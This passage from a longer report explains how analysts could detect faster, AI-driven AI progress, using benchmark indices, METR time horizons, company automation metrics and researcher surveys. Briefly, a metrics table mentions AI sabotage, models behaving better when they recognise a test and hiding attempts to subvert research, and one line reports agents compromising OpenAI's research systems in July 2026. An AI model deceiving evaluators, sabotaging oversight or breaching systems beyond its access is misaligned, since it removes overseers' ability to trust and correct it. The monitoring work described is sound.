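An observer could also miss a gradual approach to a regime change by tracking the wrong series. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has several dimensions, stable fluctuations in some of them can mask growing variance and autocorrelation in another. Averaging many benchmarks could similarly hide a loss of stability in AI research. The absence of a signal would therefore be weak evidence that takeoff was far off.

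An explosion built from separate improvements might leave a different pattern. If every improvement were the same size, they would tend to arrive in waves that came closer together as the explosion approached. Li and colleagues calculated the average strength of these waves across many possible histories. If each improvement doubles capability, the waves change the arrival rate by only about three parts in a thousand trillion. They reach 11 per cent only if each improvement makes research ten times faster. The waves are also useless as a warning because an observer would need to know the date of the explosion to line them up.

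A more practical option is to create a small disturbance on purpose, which Dakos describes as the most direct way to measure recovery. An AI company could give a better model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and compare how much progress the two groups made. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether AI was becoming more useful for research. These trials would measure part of the feedback directly, without needing decades of data on random fluctuations. They would not be enough to measure *R*, which also depends on how quickly research gets harder and how many of the gains reach the next model.

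## Detecting faster AI progress in benchmark scores

Outsiders would probably notice a change in the speed of AI progress first in benchmark scores, because companies usually publish them when they release a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Combined benchmark data suggest that the speed of progress roughly doubled during 2024, but the first published signs came about a year later.

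### Why one benchmark is not enough

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only within a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100 per cent, so scores follow an S-curve even if capability rises steadily. The table shows this for an invented benchmark. In the first row, capability rises by the same amount every year. In the second, it rises twice as fast from year 2.

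| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 2% | 14% | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| Twice as fast after year 2 | 2% | 14% | 60% | 99% | 100% |

In the first row, the score gains 12 points in the first year, 46 in the second, 33 in the third and 6 in the fourth. That could look like a takeoff followed by a plateau, although the pace of progress hasn't changed. The real acceleration in the second row adds only 6 points in year 3 and 1 in year 4.

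An analyst who knew the shape of the curve could convert each score back into capability, but this works badly near the ends. On this benchmark, going from 50 to 51 per cent takes about a week of steady progress, while going from 98 to 99 per cent takes four months. Switching to a harder benchmark doesn't solve the problem unless the analyst knows how much harder it is. If models master several benchmarks in quick succession, the benchmarks may simply have been about equally difficult.

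### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Its equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = *σ*(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

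*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50 per cent. The slope *α*<sub>*b*</sub> is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise gradually as models improve. The table above uses *D* = 2, *α* = 4 and capability that starts at 1 and grows by 0.55 a year.

The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that the results overlapped. The overlap lets them compare an old model and a new one that share no benchmark, because other models link the two. The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The equation contains no dates, yet the estimated capability of the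 best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI launched a rescaled version of this measure in October 2025 as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

The estimates are least certain for the newest models and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, which the paper suggests makes the fit overestimate its difficulty. Later results can then change the scores of models already in the index. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the data of 1 September 2026, but 162 in Lee's later comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. As with productivity data, a fair test of an alarm would have to use the index as it stood at the time.

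### Testing the alarm on artificial data

To test how quickly the method could detect an acceleration, the researchers generated artificial data with a known rate of progress. A typical run contained 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Capability rose at a steady rate until the start of 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they discarded scores below 5 or above 95 per cent.

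They then estimated capability from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one kink, mainly to frontier models (those that were the best when released). They estimated the kink's date as part of the fit. The alarm fired if the acceleration ratio, which is the slope after the kink divided by the slope before it, passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, the alarm detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when every model accelerated, 27 per cent faster than when only a quarter of them did. Increasing the noise eightfold made the wait 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of four predicted by the two-thirds power rule for a change of slope.

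The rule fits less well when the size of the acceleration changes. A fourfold acceleration adds three times as much to the slope as a doubling, and an eightfold one adds seven times as much. The rule therefore predicts that detecting a fourfold acceleration takes about half as long as detecting a doubling, and detecting an eightfold one about a quarter as long. In the simulations, the size of the acceleration made little difference to the detection time.

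One likely reason is that models reach the top of the benchmarks sooner when progress is faster. With a slope of 4, a model passes 95 per cent once its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by 0.74 units. Models that start with capability equal to difficulty would take 16 months to reach that gap after a doubling of speed, but little more than two months after an eightfold acceleration. The strongest evidence of a large acceleration would therefore be among the scores that the researchers discarded. The data also contained only about five new models a month, few of which would set a record, so two or three months may be close to the shortest possible wait for detection.

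The alarm rule may be another reason for the quick detections, because it responds to the size of the ratio without accounting for its uncertainty. A slope fitted to a few models can easily come out twice as steep as the old one by chance, so some of those detections were probably luck. In artificial data with no acceleration, the alarm still fired 38 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

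With so many false alarms, a single alarm is weak evidence. If the rule catches 90 per cent of real accelerations and an observer starts with a 10 per cent belief that one has happened, an alarm should raise that belief to only 21 per cent. The paper recommends using the method to flag cases for further investigation, and suggests that sequential tests might make it more reliable. A simple improvement would be to require the change of slope to exceed several standard errors, though detection would then take longer. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports false-positive rates of only 5 to 15 per cent for a different detector, but tested it only on simulated data with other kinds of growth and noise.

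### The break of 2024

When the researchers applied their method to real scores from 2023 onwards, they found a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year afterwards. The acceleration ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the alarm did not fire even with well over a year of data after the break. Including the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the estimated break to mid-2024.

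METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. Their doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. This is useful support, but the two measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and both rely heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check.

METR published its time horizons in March 2025, about 11 months after the estimated break, and noted the possible speed-up. Five months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. That made progress perhaps 50 per cent faster than before. The Rosetta Stone paper followed in late 2025, about 20 months after the break. The recognition lag was therefore between one and two years, compared with two to three months in the simulations.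 Much of the difference arose because the necessary measures did not exist in 2024.

By April 2026 the evidence was stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves on four measures of capability. For each measure, the analysts fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added an observation and repeated the process. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

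Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. They started at a higher level than earlier models, and their capability rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the analysts could not determine a precise growth rate.

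A jump combined with a steeper slope may explain why the Rosetta Stone paper dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A line with a kink cannot jump, so it has to start climbing faster before September to reach the higher level by then. On Epoch AI's current trend lines, reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the older trend and gained on it by about 8 points a year. If both lines are extended, they cross in February 2024. An analyst who looked for a cause in early 2024 could therefore be searching the wrong period.

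The timing of the break also doesn't identify a single cause. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies began using more computing power on each answer, made much heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and released models that reason in writing. None of these changes requires AI to have done the research, so the break is evidence of faster progress but not of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

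The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models have only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a test could easily have missed an acceleration.

It is also unclear how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was very low, but that becomes harder once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budget. A surge that faded for this reason would be a long fluctuation rather than a regime change.

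### What the index showed in autumn 2026

Epoch AI updated its trend with data from 1 September 2026. Since September 2024, the best score had risen by 14 points a year in roughly a straight line, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the line gives a predicted score of 168 for a model that sets a new record in mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent prediction band from 164 to 174.

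An observer could use the top of this band as an alarm. If progress had doubled in speed in June 2026, when the last record-setting model in the data came out, a typical record-setter would have passed the top of the band after about five months. If the speed of progress had not changed, each new record-setter would have a 5 per cent chance of landing above the band. About seven record-setters have appeared each year, so this would cause a false alarm roughly every three years. False alarms could come in clusters, since an error in the fitted trend would affect several models in a row.

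According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, first scored 166. That is inside the band for any date from September to early December, so it isn't evidence of a further doubling since June.

A smaller change would be harder to detect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress on Anthropic's own version of the index after October 2025. Fitting a kink at that date to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September data gives a slope of about 12.5 points a year before it and 17 after it, a ratio of 1.4. The change in slope is only two standard errors from zero. With so few models, this is just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level, even if the observer chose the date in advance. The public index is therefore consistent with a modest acceleration since late 2025 but does not establish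 one.

### Time horizons are running out of tasks

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than the ECI because they are measured in hours of human work rather than index points. But equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore requires much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

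A model series that passes through this flat region will seem to accelerate and then slow down. The Rosetta Stone paper's conversion between capability and time horizon puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about four minutes and o1 (December 2024) at about 45 minutes, so frontier models crossed the region mostly in 2023 and 2024. Correcting for this distortion would make progress in those years look slower, which would probably strengthen the case for a speed-up in 2025.

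Errors in the human times matter less for detecting a change of speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Making all the horizons too short by the same proportion doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic scale. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks.

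A more serious problem is that the best models can now do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left few tasks hard enough to measure the limit of its abilities.

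The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the interval spans more than a year of progress. In the earlier example of monthly AI capability, the noise this interval implies would lengthen the wait from seven months to 10 or 11.

Adding a longer task requires someone to spend days or weeks working on it to find out how long it takes. METR has often estimated the time instead, which adds another source of error. Cotra also questions whether a horizon of several weeks would mean much. Unlike debugging a single failing test, a month-long software project can be usefully split among several people. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need, rather than one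 person.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new task suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

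A new set of tasks lets METR measure stronger models, but it can also create a false break in the trend. If the new tasks are relatively easy for AI given the time they take people, measured time horizons will rise as soon as METR switches to them. The safest comparison tests both old and new models on the new tasks. Even then, the end of the series may have gaps, because METR's limited capacity can delay measurements or cause it to skip some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

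### Unreleased models

Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release or let others test. A company could use a much stronger model for its own research for months before the index changed. Globaia reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's published one mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would postpone detection by the same amount without changing the slope of the scores. A growing delay would hide part of the acceleration. If the delay rose from three months to six over a year, the public would see only nine months of progress in that year, and a doubling of speed would look like a 50 per cent increase. If the delay fell from six months to three, steady progress would look 25 per cent faster for a year. An observer can partly correct for this by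 asking companies when they finished training each model and when they first used it internally.

### Spending more on each answer

Companies can also raise scores by letting a model use more computing power on each question. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this, and they set many of the recent records. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.8 to 3 points higher than the standard versions released on the same days. That difference equals roughly two months of progress at the current rate.

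A one-time increase in spending per answer raises the index once. If spending keeps rising, the index climbs faster for as long as companies are willing to pay. To separate the effect of spending from other causes of progress, an observer could track the best score available at a fixed cost per question. A break in the main index but not in the fixed-cost series would suggest that higher spending caused it.

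A surge in spending on chips could also cause a break in the index that looks the same as one caused by AI speeding up the search for better methods. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year if the computing power used for training had stayed the same. That is a little over half the actual trend, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

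### Training for the test

Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or publish only favorable scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which major AI companies had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. It used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

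Even a real advantage of this size would not make progress look faster unless tuning increased over time. The test cannot rule out such an increase, because it gives only one average for the whole period. Repeating it for each new generation of models could show whether the gap grows.

Real progress in a few fields can also make the general trend look faster than it is. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, but it scored 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A single index averages over such differences, so adding more mathematics benchmarks could raise its slope without any change in the models. Publishing a separate trend for each field would show when this happens.

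Scores are also a weak guide to how useful a model is for ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI. The study compared models at only one date, so it can't show whether progress on such tasks is accelerating too.

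*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly than the inferred one from June to October 2026. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to time horizons, since METR has few reliable measurements of long horizons to check the conversion against. But if the difference in growth persists, an alarm based on benchmarks could correctly detect faster progress on tests while work inside AI companies was speeding up much less.

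## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

If AI began to speed up its own development, it would take over more research tasks and researchers would find improvements faster. Published benchmark scores would change only after a company had built those improvements into a new model, trained it and released it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that researchers at leading AI companies often start using new models before the public can. Records of research work inside these companies could therefore reveal a feedback loop months before public benchmarks do.

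Even these records lag somewhat behind the change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI's role in AI research and warns that many of them register automation only after it has happened. Tests of whether a model can do research tasks give an earlier signal, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can use it for that task. But a company may not use a model for everything it can do, and using it may not speed up progress.

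### Fourteen metrics and who holds the data

Chan and colleagues divide their metrics into experiments on AI systems, surveys of researchers, records of daily operations and data about the organisation.

| Kind | Metric | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Scores on AI research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
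| Experiment | People alone, AI alone and both together on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the tasks and on people's skill |
| Experiment | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | Staged sabotage may not resemble the real thing |
| Experiment | Tests for deception and other misbehaviour | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
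| Experiment | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Gains can have causes other than AI |
| Survey | Staff estimates of AI's usefulness | Companies | Novelty can inflate the answers |
| Survey | AI's role in major decisions | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Companies | Company priorities also change |
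| Operations | Defects in AI-produced work | Companies | Checks may miss the errors AI tends to make |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies | AI may hide its attempts |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, partly public | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Organisation | Division of computing power among activities | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Customer demand also affects the division |
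| Organisation | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies | Chip prices also affect the share |
| Organisation | Actions AI may take without approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The metrics on sabotage, misbehaviour, defects and subversion mainly measure whether people can still supervise the research, rather than how fast it is progressing. The most direct measure of speed is the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. An observer can plot the logarithm of the amount over time and test for a change in slope, but the test can't show whether AI caused the change. A trial comparing people with and without AI can, but only for the tasks in the trial.

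Relying on one metric is risky. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and other research costs, so computing makes up 75 per cent of the total. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys the same number of chips, computing's share rises to 82 per cent, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

Companies also have reasons to distort the figures. They may exaggerate their results to attract customers and staff, or understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the data and that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

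Even accurate figures can hide an acceleration, because research may depend on one task that only people can do. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as before. Raising *a* from 10 to 15 per cent increases the speed by only 6 per cent, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it. An alarm that gave equal weight to every five-point rise in automation would miss when those rises began to matter most.

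### How many tasks agents finish

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed records of how its researchers use AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day in November. High spending shows that researchers expect agents to be useful, but it doesn't show how often the agents succeed.

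The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), includes estimates of success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these shares of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

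Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could finish at a given success rate had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months, which is broadly in line with METR's public time horizons. Measurements on two dates can show that agents improved, but showing that they were improving faster than before takes at least three dates, and more if the estimates are noisy.

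The mix of tasks can also change the success rate. In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two tasks, the overall success rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring grew to 70 per cent of the total, the rate would rise to 63 per cent without any improvement in the agents. In OpenAI's September data, monitoring grew strongly between January and August. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work. Running each new model on the same sample of old tasks would avoid both problems.

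A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate that includes assisted work would differ greatly from the November figures.

OpenAI also found that fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of its main support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too. Events inside the company can distort these measures as well. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for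 two weeks. An analyst whose data began in late July could mistake the recovery for an acceleration.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first result for AI's share of research, from September 2026, was that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people produced the other 74 per cent at their old speed, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what they could produce alone. The true figure could be higher, since AI may also help with work that people lead, or lower if Claude leads work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. A single measurement also can't show a trend. Anthropic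 plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such metrics.

### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code are easier to count than successful tasks. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared projects as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might imply for research. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with.

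The calculation uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code<sup>*β*</sup> × other work<sup>1−*β*</sup>,

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. If code rises from 1 to 8 and other work stays at 1, research output rises from 1 to 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83. Kwa calls this the researcher uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast.

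The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tested this with a more general function, in which the uplift is

*U* = [*βg*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>.

Here *g* is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *σ* measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute (*σ* = 0.5), researchers shift their time from coding to the tasks that hold them back. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make coding 23 times faster, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (*σ* = 2), researchers spend most of their time on it, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough and the uplift is 2.91. The three estimates are close partly by luck, because the uplift depends least on *σ* when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold rise used here.

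The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83, the real increase in Anthropic's code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thought the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold, because AI code may be wordier and much of it may have little value. That would reduce the uplift to 1.6. Kwa replies that code output rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordiness probably doesn't explain most of that rise. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

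An alarm based on code output could still go off by mistake. If a new model wrote twice as many lines to do the same job, the count would double and the estimated uplift would rise by 41 per cent, with no gain in research. The count is also averaged over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so it would change if occasional contributors stopped coding.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

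A researcher who works 2.83 times as fast does not make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

research speed = researcher uplift<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>.

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. The table applies both formulas to Anthropic's figures for three quarters.

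| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher uplift | Research speed at fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The code count more than tripled between the first row and the last, while estimated research speed rose by only about 40 per cent. The exponents are rough guesses, so the last column is much less certain than the first.

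The formula also shows why it is difficult to tell how much AI has contributed. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which multiplies research speed by 3<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.6. One year of growth in computing power therefore speeds up research almost as much as AI agents had in total by spring 2026. If a company's research output nearly tripled, an observer could not credit AI with any of the increase without knowing how much computing power the company had used.

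Faster research also might not change the pace of progress permanently. In standard growth models, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a single rise in research speed makes progress faster only for a while. Progress keeps accelerating only if the uplift keeps rising, so the trend in uplift matters more than its level in any one quarter.

These estimates give an idea of how much earlier a company could detect a change from its own records. Suppose that, in the earlier example of monthly AI capability with a seven-month doubling time, progress suddenly became 1.77 times as fast and stayed that way. Detecting the change would take about nine months of public data, plus any delay before release. A company could see the extra code within weeks, but this would be weaker evidence because the company would have to infer faster progress from it using two uncertain formulas.

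### What researchers report

Another way to estimate the uplift is to ask the people who use the tools. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and about value (how much more valuable their work had become). If a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of a day, but the project hardly needed one, the gain in speed is large and the gain in value is small.

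The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One version also asked about other years, and its medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

Wrong estimates can still show a trend if people are wrong by the same proportion every time. But the estimates differed between wordings by almost as much as the reported gain over a year, so a company that reworded its survey could create a false break in the trend. METR hopes to question the same people again, which would also show whether their forecasts for 2027 came true.

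There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew its earlier research on how badly people judge their own productivity.

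In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could do with AI. The developers thought AI had reduced the time their tasks took by about 20 per cent, but it had increased it by about 20 per cent.

The trial is strong evidence that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. METR ran a second trial in late 2025. Kwa says that when METR later tried to measure the effect, it could not run a randomised trial because AI had become so useful that developers preferred to work with it. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of everyone else will underestimate the gain. Randomised trials, the best check on self-reports,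 are therefore becoming harder to run as companies start to rely on those reports.

Estimates of AI's contribution at Anthropic in early 2026 varied with the measure used. Contributors were producing several times as much code as in the past, and the median employee in an internal survey reported a fourfold increase in output. In April, however, the company put AI's effect on its overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. All three figures could be correct, because the first measures code, the second personal output and the third overall progress.

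### Tests of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research ability have covered engineering, where a computer can check the result. Chan and colleagues list tests in which agents fix software, compete in machine-learning contests or try to reproduce published papers from scratch. Another test, RE-Bench, compares agents with human experts on research engineering. These tests give agents a goal and a way to measure success, but researchers often have to choose both themselves.

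There is less evidence on the less structured parts of research. In a 2025 experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, Wen and colleagues found that AI systems in some cases predicted better than human experts which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks. But choosing between two finished ideas is easier than producing a good one, and the benchmark scores gave this choice a clear right answer. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what agents wrote between January and August 2026, although a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out.

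Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Such benchmarks are expensive because a realistic one needs a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material secret, and if they published it, models could learn the answers in training.

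### Why more data may not settle the argument

Better measurements may not bring agreement, because people disagree about how research works. Toner and colleagues describe four models of what could happen as AI takes over more research. The last column of the table lists what an observer might see in each case.

| Model | What happens to research | What an observer might see later |
|---|---|---|
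| Explosion | AI overcomes each bottleneck and the gains compound | Automation and the pace of progress both keep rising |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but each gain yields less | Automation keeps rising while progress slows |
| Amdahl's law | A few tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest | The same human tasks take up more and more of researchers' time |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers spend their time on tasks that did not exist before |

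All four models predict that AI will do a growing share of research at first, so the OpenAI and Anthropic figures fit all of them. Someone who expects an explosion can treat the 25 per cent success rate on code for running models as the next problem that AI will solve, while someone who expects a plateau can treat it as a sign of the bottleneck to come. Toner and colleagues give the similar example of models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, which some experts attributed to a limit in the models' general intelligence and others to poor software tools that companies would soon improve.

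The problem remains even with access to internal data. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of this evidence from the published assessment.

Some observations could still narrow the disagreement. The most useful would combine a measure of automation with a measure of progress, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If AI's share of research rose for two years while efficiency improved no faster, the explosion model would become less plausible, although its supporters could still argue that one last bottleneck would soon disappear. Records of researchers' time could show whether people were still finding new work that AI could not do. How a company divides computing power between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people would show how far its managers trust AI's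 judgement.

The speed at which AI climbs the ladder would also help show whether progress will plateau. If AI mastered engineering over several years, experiments in one year and the choice of ideas in a few months, it would be harder to argue for a plateau. But Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data from the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. The observations most likely to settle the argument could therefore come with little time left to act on them.

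## Company acceleration thresholds and the Anthropic case of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for faster AI progress in their safety policies. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its threshold. At the end of the month, people still disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

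### What sets off each company's alarm

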